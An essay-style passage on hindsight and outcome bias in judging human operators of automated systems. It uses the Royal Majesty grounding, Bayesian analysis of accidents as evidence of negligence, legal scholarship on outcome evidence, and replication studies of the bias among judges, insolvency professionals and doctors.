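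As a safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres. But both calculations now used the same heading and speed, so they continued to agree while wind and current carried the ship off its route. Degani, in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, puts the error at half a mile for every hour of sailing. The officers marked the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they read it from the GPS. The map on the radar screen also used the GPS, so an officer who checked the chart against the map would have found that they matched, although both were wrong.

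The signs of trouble came on the second evening.

| Time on 10 June | What the officers saw or heard | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 to 18:00 | Hourly GPS positions put the ship on its route. | By 17:00 the ship was about 14 miles off it. |
| 18:45 | The chief officer saw a radar target seven miles away, when and where he expected the BA buoy, which marked the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. | The target was probably the AR buoy, which marked a wreck 15 miles from BA. |
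| 19:20 | The target passed 1.5 miles to port, but glare from the setting sun hid it. | It was the wrong buoy. |
| 20:00 | The second officer took over after a briefing on traffic, course, speed and position. | Nobody had identified the buoy by eye. |
| Soon after 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights. | The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the lanes do not normally see. |
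| About 21:45 | The second officer had not seen the next buoy, BB, but the GPS showed the ship on its route. | The buoy was about 16 miles away. |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead. | The ship was heading for a shoal. |

At 18:45 the chief officer had good grounds for his mistake. The target appeared at the expected time, bearing and distance, exactly on the buoy's symbol on the radar map. By coincidence, the ship was off its route by about the distance between the wrong buoy and the right one.

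The officers also thought they knew what a GPS failure looked like. On earlier voyages the signal had sometimes become unreliable for a few minutes, which made the radar map jump about and usually set off the autopilot's alarm. Neither happened this time. The letters "DR" and "SOL" had also appeared during those earlier episodes, and the NTSB suggested that officers may have learned to pay little attention to them. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen the letters on this voyage, though they understood what the letters meant.

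The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May and had three weeks of on-the-job training but no classroom or simulator course on the navigation system. He regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, and he had no sign that the GPS had failed. Soon after taking over, he reduced the radar range from 12 miles to six. When the lookouts reported the lights and later the discoloured water, he acknowledged the reports and did nothing more.

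The master, who commanded the ship, phoned or visited the bridge repeatedly that evening to ask about the buoys. The chief officer told him that the ship had passed BA, but not that he had identified it only by radar. The second officer twice told him that he had seen BB, which was untrue. He later said that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Nobody told the master about the red lights. Satisfied, he left the bridge at about 22:10. Ten minutes later the ship swerved. He ran back, switched on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away, but it was too late to turn.

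Parts of the NTSB's analysis work backwards from the grounding and so turn the evening into a list of missed chances. The NTSB said the officers should have compared GPS with Loran-C. It also said the second officer should have been concerned when he didn't see the BB buoy, and again when the lookouts reported the red lights, and that if he had then set the radar to its 12-mile range, he would have detected Nantucket.

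The timing of that last claim is doubtful. When the lookouts reported the red lights, the ship still had about 24 miles to sail before it grounded ten miles from Nantucket. It must therefore have been at least 14 miles from the island, and Degani puts it at 25, so the 12-mile setting would not have shown the island until later in the watch. The NTSB's point about Loran-C is much stronger, because a comparison at any time that evening would have exposed an error of 14 miles or more.

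Following events in the order they happened also shows how the evidence was divided among the crew. The chief officer knew he had not seen the first buoy, the second officer knew he had not seen the next one, and the lookouts had seen the lights. The master was trying to understand the situation, but he knew none of this. No one had the complete list of warnings until the investigators had interviewed everyone.

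In some places the NTSB also judged the crew's actions by what they knew at the time. At about 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship in English, giving a position about 17 miles from where the ship's second officer believed he was. The call conveyed no urgency, and the fishermen otherwise spoke Portuguese. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not respond. Its finding of probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings, but also the cruise line's inadequate training and the design of the navigation system and its procedures.

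It also took something like Dekker's fifth step by describing the officers' dependence on the autopilot's alarm as a "primary/backup inversion", in which people stop checking the main indicator because they expect a backup to warn them. It had found the same pattern in a 1987 airliner crash at Detroit, where the crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the position of the flaps. A shipping company can learn from an airline accident described in these terms, but a finding such as "the second officer ignored the lookouts" applies only to one night on one ship.

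### Objections and replies

Dekker calls local rationality, the principle that people do what makes sense to them at the time, one of the most important empirical findings in human factors. But he also writes that people's actions have to make sense to them, "otherwise they would not do it". "It made sense at the time" seems to be true of nearly any act, and if no act could count against the principle, it is an assumption rather than a finding.

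This assumption can still be useful because it makes investigators look for a specific explanation, which evidence can show to be wrong. If the officers missed the letters on the GPS display because the display was poor, other people using it should have missed them too. Over 33 hours, three watch officers and the master all did. This is some evidence against the idea that one careless man caused the accident, but it is not conclusive, because all four worked on the same bridge and may have shared bad habits. The same argument does not apply to the false report about the BB buoy, which only the second officer made.

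A reconstruction also depends on hindsight. Dekker suggests starting with the action or event that the investigator judges to have set the accident in motion, and nobody can identify that without knowing the outcome. The investigator must also rely on witnesses who know the outcome and may have something to lose. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The true gap was then about 14 miles, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been cross-checking deliberately. He may have misread the display, misremembered or lied. Dekker quotes Woods's advice to trust an account more once it resolves every anomaly, but the chief officer's testimony remains unexplained. The second officer had left the country by the time the NTSB learned of the fishermen's radio call, so investigators could not establish whether he had heard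 it.

A reconstruction in which every step makes sense could also persuade readers that the officers had no real chance of avoiding the shoal, although a glance at the Loran-C would have been enough. Roese and Vohs reported that people find an outcome more inevitable when they have a good story about it.

The researchers also have a reason to prefer causes that lie in organisations and technology. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) admits that people who study error are "participant observers" who want to change both. The book opens with a parable in which "enlightened people" defend an operator who entered the wrong number and blame the managers and designers instead. The designers protest that they didn't know what the consequences would be, and the enlightened people have no answer when a voice in the crowd reminds them that they have the benefit of hindsight.

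The objection applies to the Royal Majesty case. The GPS manufacturer marked dead-reckoning positions as invalid and assumed that other equipment would read the mark. The autopilot's manufacturer assumed that a GPS receiver without a signal would send blank fields or stop transmitting. Both assumptions were understandable, because the industry standard had no agreed way to identify dead reckoning. Yet the NTSB concluded that the autopilot's manufacturer "should have" programmed it to read the mark. Anyone who objects to that phrase in judgments of a ship's officer has to explain why it is acceptable for an engineer. To be consistent, investigators must also reconstruct the situation of the engineers and managers, even if this leaves nobody obvious to blame.

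Some mariners thought the official findings already favoured the officers too much. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* complained that the NTSB had focused on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics" and mentioned ordinary navigation practice only in part of one sentence. This criticism is fair to the emphasis of the probable-cause statement but not to the whole investigation, which also found that the chief officer and second officer had not followed good watchkeeping practices.

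The complaint exposes a limit to Dekker's criticism of procedures found afterwards. Sailors have long known not to rely on a single source for their position, because an instrument can be convincing but wrong. The company's instructions did not require officers to compare GPS with Loran-C, so a finding that they should have done so rests on general seamanship. But under a guide kept on the ship's bridge, they were supposed to call the master if they failed to sight a navigation mark when expected. That rule was written for the situation the second officer was in at 21:45, so the investigators did not need hindsight to find it relevant.

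The most serious objection for anyone judging fault is that the principle of local rationality does not distinguish reckless acts from others, because a reckless person also has goals and beliefs that make the act seem sensible. For example, an officer who skips every check because he wants to finish a film is locally rational.

Supporters of this view reply that explaining an act does not excuse it. Woods and Cook call an act rational when it fits the person's own knowledge and goals, and they say explicitly that it may not fit an external standard. Negligence is such a standard. A reconstruction can establish what an officer knew and could realistically have noticed, but somebody still has to decide whether a reasonable officer would have done more. Employers face a similar question when they consider discipline under "just culture" policies.

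The answers can differ between one person's actions on the same night. The second officer's failure to notice the small letters on a display in another room looks largely like a fault in the equipment and training. His failure to respond to the red lights is harder to defend, though his trust in the GPS explains it. We can condemn his false report without hindsight, because he knew when he made it that he had not seen the buoy. The report would have been just as wrong if the ship had docked in Boston on time.

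## The view that outcomes are legitimate evidence and operators remain answerable

People who defend the use of outcomes point out that careless work leads to accidents more often than careful work does. An accident is therefore a reason to suspect carelessness, and a court that ignores it discards information. This argument is compatible with the before-the-event standard, because an outcome may help a court work out what the operator did or knew at the time. Without the grounding, for example, probably nobody would have discovered the second officer's false report. A separate argument is that an operator who accepts a duty to watch a system must answer for failing to watch it.

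### How one accident changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. For an operator whose shift ended in an accident, the rule is:

Odds of carelessness after the accident = odds before it × (probability of an accident if careless ÷ probability of an accident if careful)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the accident is no evidence either way.

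Suppose that 10% of operators are careless, and that a shift ends in an accident with probability 0.02 if the operator is careless and 0.005 if the operator is careful. In 10,000 shifts, careless operators work 1,000 and have 20 accidents, while careful operators work 9,000 and have 45. Careless operators therefore account for 20 of the 65 accidents, so an accident raises the probability that the operator is careless from 10% to about 31%.

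Tripling one's suspicion in this way is rational, but more than two-thirds of the accidents still happen to careful operators, because they far outnumber careless ones. A civil court deciding on the balance of probabilities therefore could not find this operator negligent on the accident alone. In *Hindsight Evidence*, the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin borrows the maxim "a brick is not a wall" from an old handbook on evidence.

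An operator's record also matters. If carelessness is a lasting trait, 100 uneventful shifts reduce the probability that an operator is careless from 10% to about 2.4%, and an accident on the next shift raises it only to about 9%. Two accidents in two shifts would raise it from 10% to 64% if they had no common cause, such as a faulty alarm.

The judge Richard Posner and the law professor Edward Cheng have argued that an unbiased civil juror should begin at even odds. Wittlin replies that a juror who wants the truth should begin with how common carelessness is and then take the accident into account. In the example, Wittlin's approach is gentler on defendants, although it may sound harsher, because it puts the probability of carelessness at 31% instead of 50%. A juror who began at even odds and then counted the accident would reach 80%.

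A reviewer has to estimate figures like 0.02 and 0.005, usually after learning of the accident, and hindsight bias can distort the estimates. Someone who now thinks the fault was easy to catch will assume that careful operators almost never miss it. If that lowers the second figure from 0.005 to 0.002, the likelihood ratio rises from 4 to 10, and Bayes' rule, correctly applied, gives a 53% probability of carelessness instead of 31%, which is enough for a verdict.

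The rule can also favour operators, because an accident is strong evidence of carelessness only where care usually prevents accidents. Bainbridge's account of monitoring suggests that even motivated people miss rare failures. The less a careful operator can do to prevent an accident, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1, and the weaker the accident is as evidence about the operator.

### When the records are complete

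In the case of the pressure alert, a complete log could remove the suspicion that the death had raised. Bayes' rule gives the same result. If the log proves that the operator took proper care, the odds of carelessness are zero, and multiplying them by four leaves them at zero. If the log leaves a 1% chance of carelessness, the accident raises it to about 4%.

The accident can still be evidence about the machine. Suppose that before the accident the plant's engineers saw a 10% chance that the automation had a hidden defect. A careful operator's shift ends in an accident with probability 0.032 if the defect is present and 0.002 if it isn't, which gives the average of 0.005 used above. In 10,000 careful shifts, the 1,000 with the defect would produce 32 accidents and the other 9,000 would produce 18, so an accident raises the probability of a defect from 10% to 64%. If nobody repairs the system,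 the estimated risk on the next careful shift rises from 0.5% to about 2.1%.

As with the pressure alert, this evidence did not exist when the operator had to act. To show that the operator could have expected a risk above 0.5%, an investigator would need something the operator could have learned beforehand, such as a record of near misses or a warning from the manufacturer.

Some economic models of negligence would drop this requirement. In *Causation and Incentives in Updating Courts*, Miller comments on one by Hylton and Zhou (2020), in which courts must determine fault as if the injurer had known how the uncertainty would turn out. A court would then treat the operator as if they had known about the hidden defect, which is hard to reconcile with the before-the-event standard.

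### The rational twin of hindsight bias

Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, explains when a court may use an accident to infer what a defendant knew. The court first treats the accident as evidence of the true risk. This is uncontroversial, since anyone would think a horse faster after hearing that it had won a race. The court then treats the true risk as evidence of what the defendant believed, which works only if the defendant was in a position to know about the risk. The outcome is also useful only if the defendant cannot or will not reveal everything they knew, because otherwise the court could rely on what the defendant says.

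Sanchirico calls this reasoning the "rational twin" of hindsight bias and proposes an experiment to separate the two. An experimenter fills one urn with 75 red and 25 black balls and another with 25 red and 75 black, then picks an urn by tossing a coin. One group privately sees a ball drawn from that urn and put back. A second group, which does not see the ball, should think there is a 50% chance that it was red.

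Both groups then see another ball drawn from the same urn, and it is red. The second group should now think it 75% likely that the urn is the mostly red one. It should also revise its estimate of the chance that the first group's private ball was red to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. The public draw is evidence about the private one even though it came later and could not have influenced it.

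If red balls represent signs of danger, the first group is like an operator who may have heard an odd noise that no instrument recorded. A pipe burst makes it somewhat more likely that there was such a noise. The justified increase in the example is 12.5 percentage points, so if people in the second group raised their estimate from 50% to 80%, an experimenter could attribute the other 17.5 points to bias.

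Few legal experiments allow this comparison. Sanchirico suggests that jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment could reasonably have supposed that the city, which had built and run the bridge, knew more about its dangers than they did. Similarly, people rating the doctors in Baron and Hershey's experiments might have imagined that a doctor had information about the particular patient. Part of the effect these experiments found may therefore have been rational.

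Sanchirico concedes that hindsight bias may lead courts to infer more from an outcome than is rational. But jurors may instead infer too little from outcomes, with hindsight bias partly making up for this, and removing the bias would then lead to more mistaken verdicts. He offers no evidence about which is true. He does accept that people are irrational when they let an outcome change their view of what they would have predicted without it, as Fischhoff's students did.

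Hedden offers a more ambitious defence in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*. He agrees that outcomes can reveal evidence the reviewer does not have, such as what a long-serving railway employee noticed before a derailment. But he argues that an outcome can be informative even when the reviewer has all the evidence, because the reviewer may be unsure how strongly that evidence pointed to the outcome. In his example, someone analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but cannot remember which of two formulas is right. One implies that an exposed person has a 99.9% chance of developing the cancer, and the other implies 0.1%. If an exposed person then develops the cancer, the first formula is almost certainly right.

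An accident may therefore provide evidence that even complete logs do not. Reviewers might have every reading the operator saw and still disagree about whether those readings meant a pipe was failing. If the pipe burst, that strengthens the case that they did.

Yet this is weak support for a finding of negligence. If experts with weeks to study the readings could not agree on what they meant without knowing the outcome, an operator with seconds to decide could hardly be unreasonable for misreading them. The support is stronger when operators are trained to recognise patterns that outsiders cannot. Hedden calls his defence partial because people may change their minds more than the evidence warrants, or for irrelevant reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

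### Whether courts should hear about the outcome

American courts have disagreed about outcome evidence. Wittlin opens with *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), which divided the judges of a federal appeals court. An officer looking for a robber ordered two men in a car to raise their hands. The driver reached into his coat, and the officer shot him dead. When the driver's family sued, the majority held that the jury should not learn that he was unarmed, because jurors must not have more information than the officer had when he fired. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help the jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer's description of it.

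Wittlin favours admitting such evidence more often. Under the federal rules, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters in the case even slightly more or less probable. A judge may still exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. An unarmed man is less likely than an armed one to move as if he were drawing a gun, so the absence of a gun is some evidence about whether the man made that movement, which the witnesses disputed.

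But Wittlin would not let a jury use the outcome to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a father who manages his children's money bets half of it on black at roulette. He has a 52.6% chance of losing. Whether the bet was prudent depends on that figure, and the jury can't judge that from where the ball landed. Similarly, a death at the chemical plant may help show whether the operator looked at the pressure reading, but not whether a 2% chance of a real fault justified a twenty-minute check.

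The size and kind of harm can also be evidence of negligence. Careful investment advisers often lose 2% of a client's money in a supposedly safe investment but rarely lose 99%. A surgical sponge left inside a patient may do less harm than a heart attack after the operation, but it is much stronger evidence of negligence because careful surgical teams almost never leave one.

The legal doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind that rarely happens without it, even with no proof of a specific careless act. If careless operators had accidents a hundred times as often as careful ones, a single accident would raise the probability that an operator was careless from 10% to about 92%. Careful monitoring of automation rarely reduces accidents that much. A high death toll is not necessarily evidence of carelessness either,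 since the number of people a burst pipe kills may depend on how many happened to be nearby.

Wittlin adds that admitting evidence of the outcome can draw out better evidence, because a defendant with exonerating records will want to produce them. This works less well for an operator whose employer or equipment manufacturer holds the logs. A court should be reluctant to hold missing records against someone who never controlled them.

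Pelled (2023), in *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, argues instead that courts should disregard the outcome in most cases, even if they reason rationally and have no hindsight bias. The earlier figures help to explain why. For the 65 operators who had accidents, a 31% estimate of the chance of carelessness is correct on average. But 45 of them were careful, and for each of those the accident moved the court's estimate further from the truth.

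Negligence defendants appear in court only after something has gone wrong, so the adjustment always counts against them. Pelled argues that this distorts people's incentives to comply with the law, so even rational courts can encourage excessive caution.

He makes two main exceptions. The first is for outcomes that could count either for or against the defendant. *Sherrod* seems to qualify, because a gun in the driver's coat would have supported the officer's account. The second is for areas where the law otherwise gives people too little reason to be careful, because extra suspicion after an accident may make up for that.

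### Peters's warning about reform

Law professor Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, thinks such a shortfall is common. Other scholars had proposed countering hindsight bias by requiring stronger proof of negligence or by judging defendants against the customs of their industry. Peters warned that these changes would favour defendants, who already have considerable advantages.

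Few victims of medical negligence make a claim. A California study found that one in ten patients injured by a doctor's negligence made one, and a New York study found one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. If ten patients each suffer $1 million of harm and only one sues, the doctors pay at most $1 million for $10 million of harm, even if the court always finds negligence. Fewer successful claims would widen this gap. Peters cites the economists' "theory of the second best", which holds that correcting one flaw in a system can make the whole worse if that flaw was offsetting another.

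Jurors are also more sceptical of claimants than many people assume. In a survey of Delaware jurors, four in five thought that people are too quick to sue, and only a third thought that most people who sue have legitimate grievances. In another study, doctors won 58% of the cases that their insurer's consultants had called "indefensible". Those consultants knew that a patient was claiming an injury, so outcome knowledge may have made them too harsh. Still, the figure shows that juries do not automatically condemn doctors when they know about an injury.

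Peters also doubts that experiments predict verdicts well. Real jurors hear fuller evidence, must justify their votes to one another, and know that their decision will affect somebody's life. He thinks these conditions could weaken the bias, but he admits that researchers had yet to test many of them. He presents the possibility as a reason for more research before changing the law.

His argument about offsetting flaws applies to the legal system as a whole. It is a good reason not to make negligence harder to prove in every case, but it does not justify tolerating a biased judgment in a particular case. If a court wrongly finds an operator careless, that finding is no fairer because other injured people never sued. The argument also has little bearing on dismissals and prosecutions, where an employer or a prosecutor, rather than the injured person, decides whether to proceed.

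### The duty to watch

The argument from accountability rests on the job the operator accepted, not on what an accident proves. A safety driver accepts a job that consists largely of watching, and with it pay, training and the authority to step in. Passengers and other road users rely on someone doing that job. It exists because the automation sometimes fails, so an operator cannot excuse a failure to watch by saying that the system nearly always works. If employers and courts excused every lapse because monitoring is boring, operators would have less reason to stay alert, and a company could claim to have a human safeguard even though no one was responsible when it failed.

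Being answerable starts with having to explain oneself. A family whose relative has died can fairly ask what the operator was doing, even if the answer clears the operator. The accident is a good reason to ask, but a judgment of fault should still depend on the conduct. (Philosophers dispute, under the name of moral luck, whether results can themselves change how blameworthy someone is.)

Cooter and Porat, in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, observe that doctors and drivers are liable in negligence when a lapse injures somebody. They object that a lapse is not necessarily negligent, since reasonable people sometimes lapse, and that liability for reasonable lapses distorts incentives to take care.

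Even a very reliable operator could eventually miss a real fault. Suppose an operator handles 50 alerts a shift for 200 shifts a year, and fails to give proper attention to one alert in 1,000. That is ten lapses a year in 10,000 alerts. If 2% of alerts are real, and lapses are equally likely on real and false alerts, the operator will overlook a real fault about once every five years. In a plant with 20 such operators, it will happen about four times a year. If the plant treats every one of these lapses as a breach of duty, it holds its operators to a standard that none of them can meet.

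The reply to the argument from accountability is therefore that a duty must be one a person can perform. Agreeing to watch a quiet screen for eight hours does not make anyone able to concentrate on it for that long. English judges sometimes make a similar allowance when they call a wrong decision an "error of judgment" rather than negligence. Gregson (2025), in *Errors of Judgment and the Reasonable Person*, argues that they use the phrase to recognise that even a reasonable person sometimes acts less than ideally. But an error of judgment can also be negligent, and Gregson notes that the House of Lords complained that the phrase "tells us nothing" about whether it was.

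This reply narrows the duty but doesn't remove it. Operators may be unable to prevent every lapse, but they can usually put away a phone, make the scheduled checks, and ask for relief when too tired to continue. Someone who accepted the job can fairly be expected to do these things, unless the employer made them impossible, for instance by leaving nobody to take over.

Deciding whether a lapse was reasonable is harder, because it depends on how often competent people in the same job make the same lapse. An employer would have to look for that rate in records of ordinary shifts, because accident files leave out harmless lapses.

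## How large the distortion is and whether professionals escape it

A judge's knowledge of the outcome would rarely change the verdict on an operator if its effect were small. Even a large effect would matter less if it appeared only in students and paid volunteers, because many of the people who judge operators do so professionally.

### Repeating the original experiments

The largest attempt to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work succeeded. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues reran the experiment in which Fischhoff told students to ignore the ending they had read, this time with 890 people. People who knew the ending still thought it more likely, and FORRT gives the effect size as d = 0.60. If you picked one person who knew the ending and one who didn't, the one who knew would give it the higher probability about two times in three, compared with one in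 two if knowing made no difference. The same team repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

Seda and colleagues (2025), in *A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, had much less success with 431 people in Brazil, finding no reliable difference between judgments made with and without the ending. The effect across all their comparisons was a very small 0.12. The uncertainty range they report, 0.07 to 0.37, would normally be centred on 0.12 but is not, so one of the three figures may be a misprint. This matters because a range that included zero would be compatible with no effect.

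The third replication that FORRT lists, by Pinto in 2024, also failed. It may report the same data as the Brazilian study, because both looked at depressive symptoms alongside hindsight bias and their conclusions have almost the same wording. If so, FORRT lists only one successful replication and one failed one, and the successful one had twice as many participants.

Outcome bias has held up better. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues gave 692 people Baron and Hershey's case of the heart operation, each with only one of the two endings. The effect was 0.77 when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the doctor had. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45, still slightly favourable, when it failed. The ratings were also nearly twice as spread out after a failure,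 so people disagreed about the doctor much more.

The same experiment casts doubt on how far people accept the before-the-event standard. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said the outcome should not count, but only 44 people in Aiyer and colleagues' much larger sample leaned that way, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". The outcome still affected the ratings of those 44 (d = 0.64), although with so small a group the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. People answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying their ratings. Even so, jurors who think the outcome should count have no reason to try to set it aside.

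### Why the estimates differ

Two reviews of research on hindsight bias found roughly the same average effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. The second average leaves out effects whose size was missing, and it would be lower if many of those were close to zero.

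An average over such varied tasks is only a rough guide to any one of them. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge and are not the kind juries answer, can produce unusually large effects. The effect also varied with how familiar people were with the task.

The measured size of hindsight bias may also depend on how the question is asked. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (2020), Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues described a struggling company and its new chief executive's rescue plan to insolvency professionals. In the first experiment, the professionals estimated the chance that the plan would end in bankruptcy. Those who did not know the outcome said 48% on average, and those who knew of the bankruptcy said 52%, an effect size of 0.20. In the second experiment, other professionals divided 100% among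 three possible outcomes. Those who did not know the outcome gave bankruptcy 34%, and those who did gave it 42%, an effect size of 0.49. The researchers had also altered a few details of the company, but they think the change of question is a likely reason for the difference.

Outcome bias looks larger than hindsight bias partly because of what researchers compare. Baron and Hershey and Aiyer and colleagues compared a good ending with a bad one but didn't include a group that wasn't told the ending, so they could not tell how much of the gap came from blame for failure and how much from credit for success. Strohmaier and colleagues included all three groups in their second experiment. On a seven-point scale where higher scores are worse, people gave a company's rescue plan an average of 2.53 when told it had saved the company, 3.63 when not told the ending, and 4.46 when told the company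 had gone bankrupt. The bankruptcy therefore accounted for only 0.83 of the 1.93-point gap between success and failure.

Measured against the before-the-event standard, the chief executive's penalty for the bankruptcy was less than half the difference between judgments after good and bad outcomes. If the heart operation worked the same way, the effect of 1.10 would greatly overstate the doctor's penalty when a patient dies.

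### From an average effect to a verdict

A verdict is a yes or a no, so the practical effect of the bias depends on how many people it moves from finding no fault to finding fault. Suppose that people's judgments of an operator follow a bell curve, and that knowing the outcome shifts the whole curve toward fault by 0.39 standard deviations, the average that Guilbault and colleagues found. If 50% of people would have found fault without knowing the outcome, 65% would do so knowing it. Likewise, 24% would rise to 38%, and where the operator's conduct was clearly acceptable and only 5% would have found fault, the figure would rise to about 10%.

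An average effect would therefore change nearly two votes on a jury of twelve in a balanced case, but less than one in a clear case. That is enough to decide some verdicts but far too small to decide most. The effect on Kamin and Rachlinski's students was much larger, a rise from 24% to 57%, which would take a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations.

### Judges compared with jurors

Judges might do better than students, since they apply the before-the-event standard in their work. Hastie and Viscusi (1998) made the most direct comparison in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, giving the same case to 95 American state judges and 277 citizens eligible for jury service. In the case, a railroad was under an order to stop running freight trains until it improved a section of track. Some participants had to decide, before any accident, whether to lift the order. Others learned that the trains had kept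 running and that an accident had damaged a river and the homes and businesses along it. They had to decide whether the railroad should pay punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation to punish reckless or malicious conduct.

Among the citizens, 33% decided against the railroad beforehand and 67% afterwards. Among the judges, the figures were 15% and 25%. Chance could have produced the judges' difference, but Hastie and Viscusi expect that a larger sample would have confirmed it. On a normal curve, these shifts equal about 0.9 standard deviations for the citizens and about 0.4 for the judges.

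The judges resisted hindsight better in their verdicts than in their estimates of the danger. Like the citizens, judges who knew about the accident put its probability at almost double the figure given by judges who didn't. They differed from the citizens mainly in how they used the estimate. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million and the accident did $24 million of damage, so under Learned Hand's formula the railroad was negligent if the chance of an accident was above 9.6%. Half of the judges who knew about the accident put the chance above about 35%. Roughly half of the judges with estimates that high awarded punitive damages, and none of the other judges did.

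If the judges had applied the 9.6% threshold to their own estimates, at least half would have found against the railroad. The demanding standard for punitive damages, which requires much more than negligence, protected the railroad, but an operator accused of ordinary negligence does not have that protection.

These judges may also not have been typical. They had all signed up for a course in law and economics, so they may have been more comfortable than most judges with weighing costs against risks, although they answered before the course began. Exxon helped to fund the research and stood to benefit from evidence that juries are bad at deciding punitive damages.

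The citizens hardly seemed to weigh costs. Among those who read that the accident had done $240,000 of damage, 66% held the railroad liable, compared with 68% of those who read that it had done $24 million. Spending $2.3 million to prevent $240,000 of damage would not be worthwhile even if the accident were certain. The citizens may have reasoned that the accident could easily have been worse, which would be a fair point under the before-the-event standard. *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999) also found that the amount of damage made no difference in this case. It did find slightly smaller hindsight effects on liability among people who took the role of jurors than among people who gave a personal opinion, so having a formal role may help a little.

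German judges also showed the bias when deciding negligence. In 2016, Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 of them a criminal case, with or without its harmful outcome. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, the judges who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and more often found the defendant negligent. Foreseeability ratings statistically accounted for the difference in negligence findings. This fits the idea that hindsight bias leads to harsher verdicts, but as with the Duluth students, the judges may have reached their verdicts before judging foreseeability. The judges were 31 years old on average and had one to eight years of trial experience, so the result may not apply to senior judges.

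Oeberst and Goeckenjan also asked how foreseeable it was that some harm would happen, without specifying which, and here knowing the outcome made no reliable difference. They suspect that the question was too vague, and that judges who knew the outcome had it in mind while the rest had to guess. Alternatively, knowing the outcome may have made one particular accident seem likelier without making the conduct seem more dangerous in general. If so, it would be safer to ask whether a control-room operator should have expected a pressure fault to hurt someone than whether the operator should have expected this pipe to burst.

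Other studies of judges have had mixed results. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Wistrich and others in which judges ignored the outcome of a police search when deciding whether the police had had sufficient grounds for it. They also cite a 2017 study by Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde in which judges considered an action more intentional when its result was severe than when it was moderate. Legal training does not reliably protect against these biases, though judges may resist them better on some questions than on others. *Hindsight bias and law*, a research review by Giroux, Coburn and colleagues, lists five areas of law that hindsight bias affects, including negligence, medical malpractice and patents.

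### Insolvency specialists and doctors

The professionals in the study by Strohmaier and colleagues resemble accident investigators more than judges do, because most of them investigate failed companies and help determine whether a director was at fault. They were mainly lawyers, accountants and trustees, with about 20 years' experience on average. The first experiment had 633 participants and the second had 836, after the researchers excluded people who had read the case too quickly, making this the largest test of professionals discussed here.

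In both experiments, professionals who knew about the bankruptcy found it more foreseeable and judged the plan less favorably. The results for legal responsibility were less consistent. In the first experiment, knowing about the bankruptcy raised the chief executive's average responsibility rating from 2.39 to 2.82 on a seven-point scale. In the second, the averages were nearly the same (3.28 and 3.32). The second experiment was a weak test, however, because the group that did not know the ending read a full description of the bankruptcy, as a hypothetical, just before answering. It also left out a question about negligence that may have produced much of the effect in the first.

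All four averages are below 4, the middle of the scale. The outcome made the professionals more critical of the chief executive, but the typical professional leaned against holding him responsible, whatever the ending.

Some professionals were more susceptible than others. Strohmaier and colleagues asked participants how strongly they believed in free will, which other research links to a wish to punish wrongdoers. The bankruptcy lowered ratings of the plan by about 0.6 standard deviations among those with a strong belief and about 0.3 among those with a weak belief. Belief in free will made no difference when the company survived and there was nobody to punish. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the bias comes partly from trouble imagining how the future looked beforehand and partly from wanting someone to blame, which more training in probability would not fix.

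Doctors have judged other doctors in several experiments of this kind. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked anaesthetists to review identical care with different results. The reviewers more often judged the care inadequate when the patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary. In a study by Zwaan and others, doctors found twice as many errors in the same diagnostic process when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

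In their own experiment, such a difference moved the average mark from a pass to a fail. Sixty-two Dutch doctors who supervise trainees in general practice marked trainees in six invented cases. In one, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung, and the patient either recovers or deteriorates because of a clot. Each supervisor saw only one ending per case, with three good endings and three bad ones in total. The trainees averaged 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered, above the Dutch pass mark of 6, and 5.25 when the patient came to harm.

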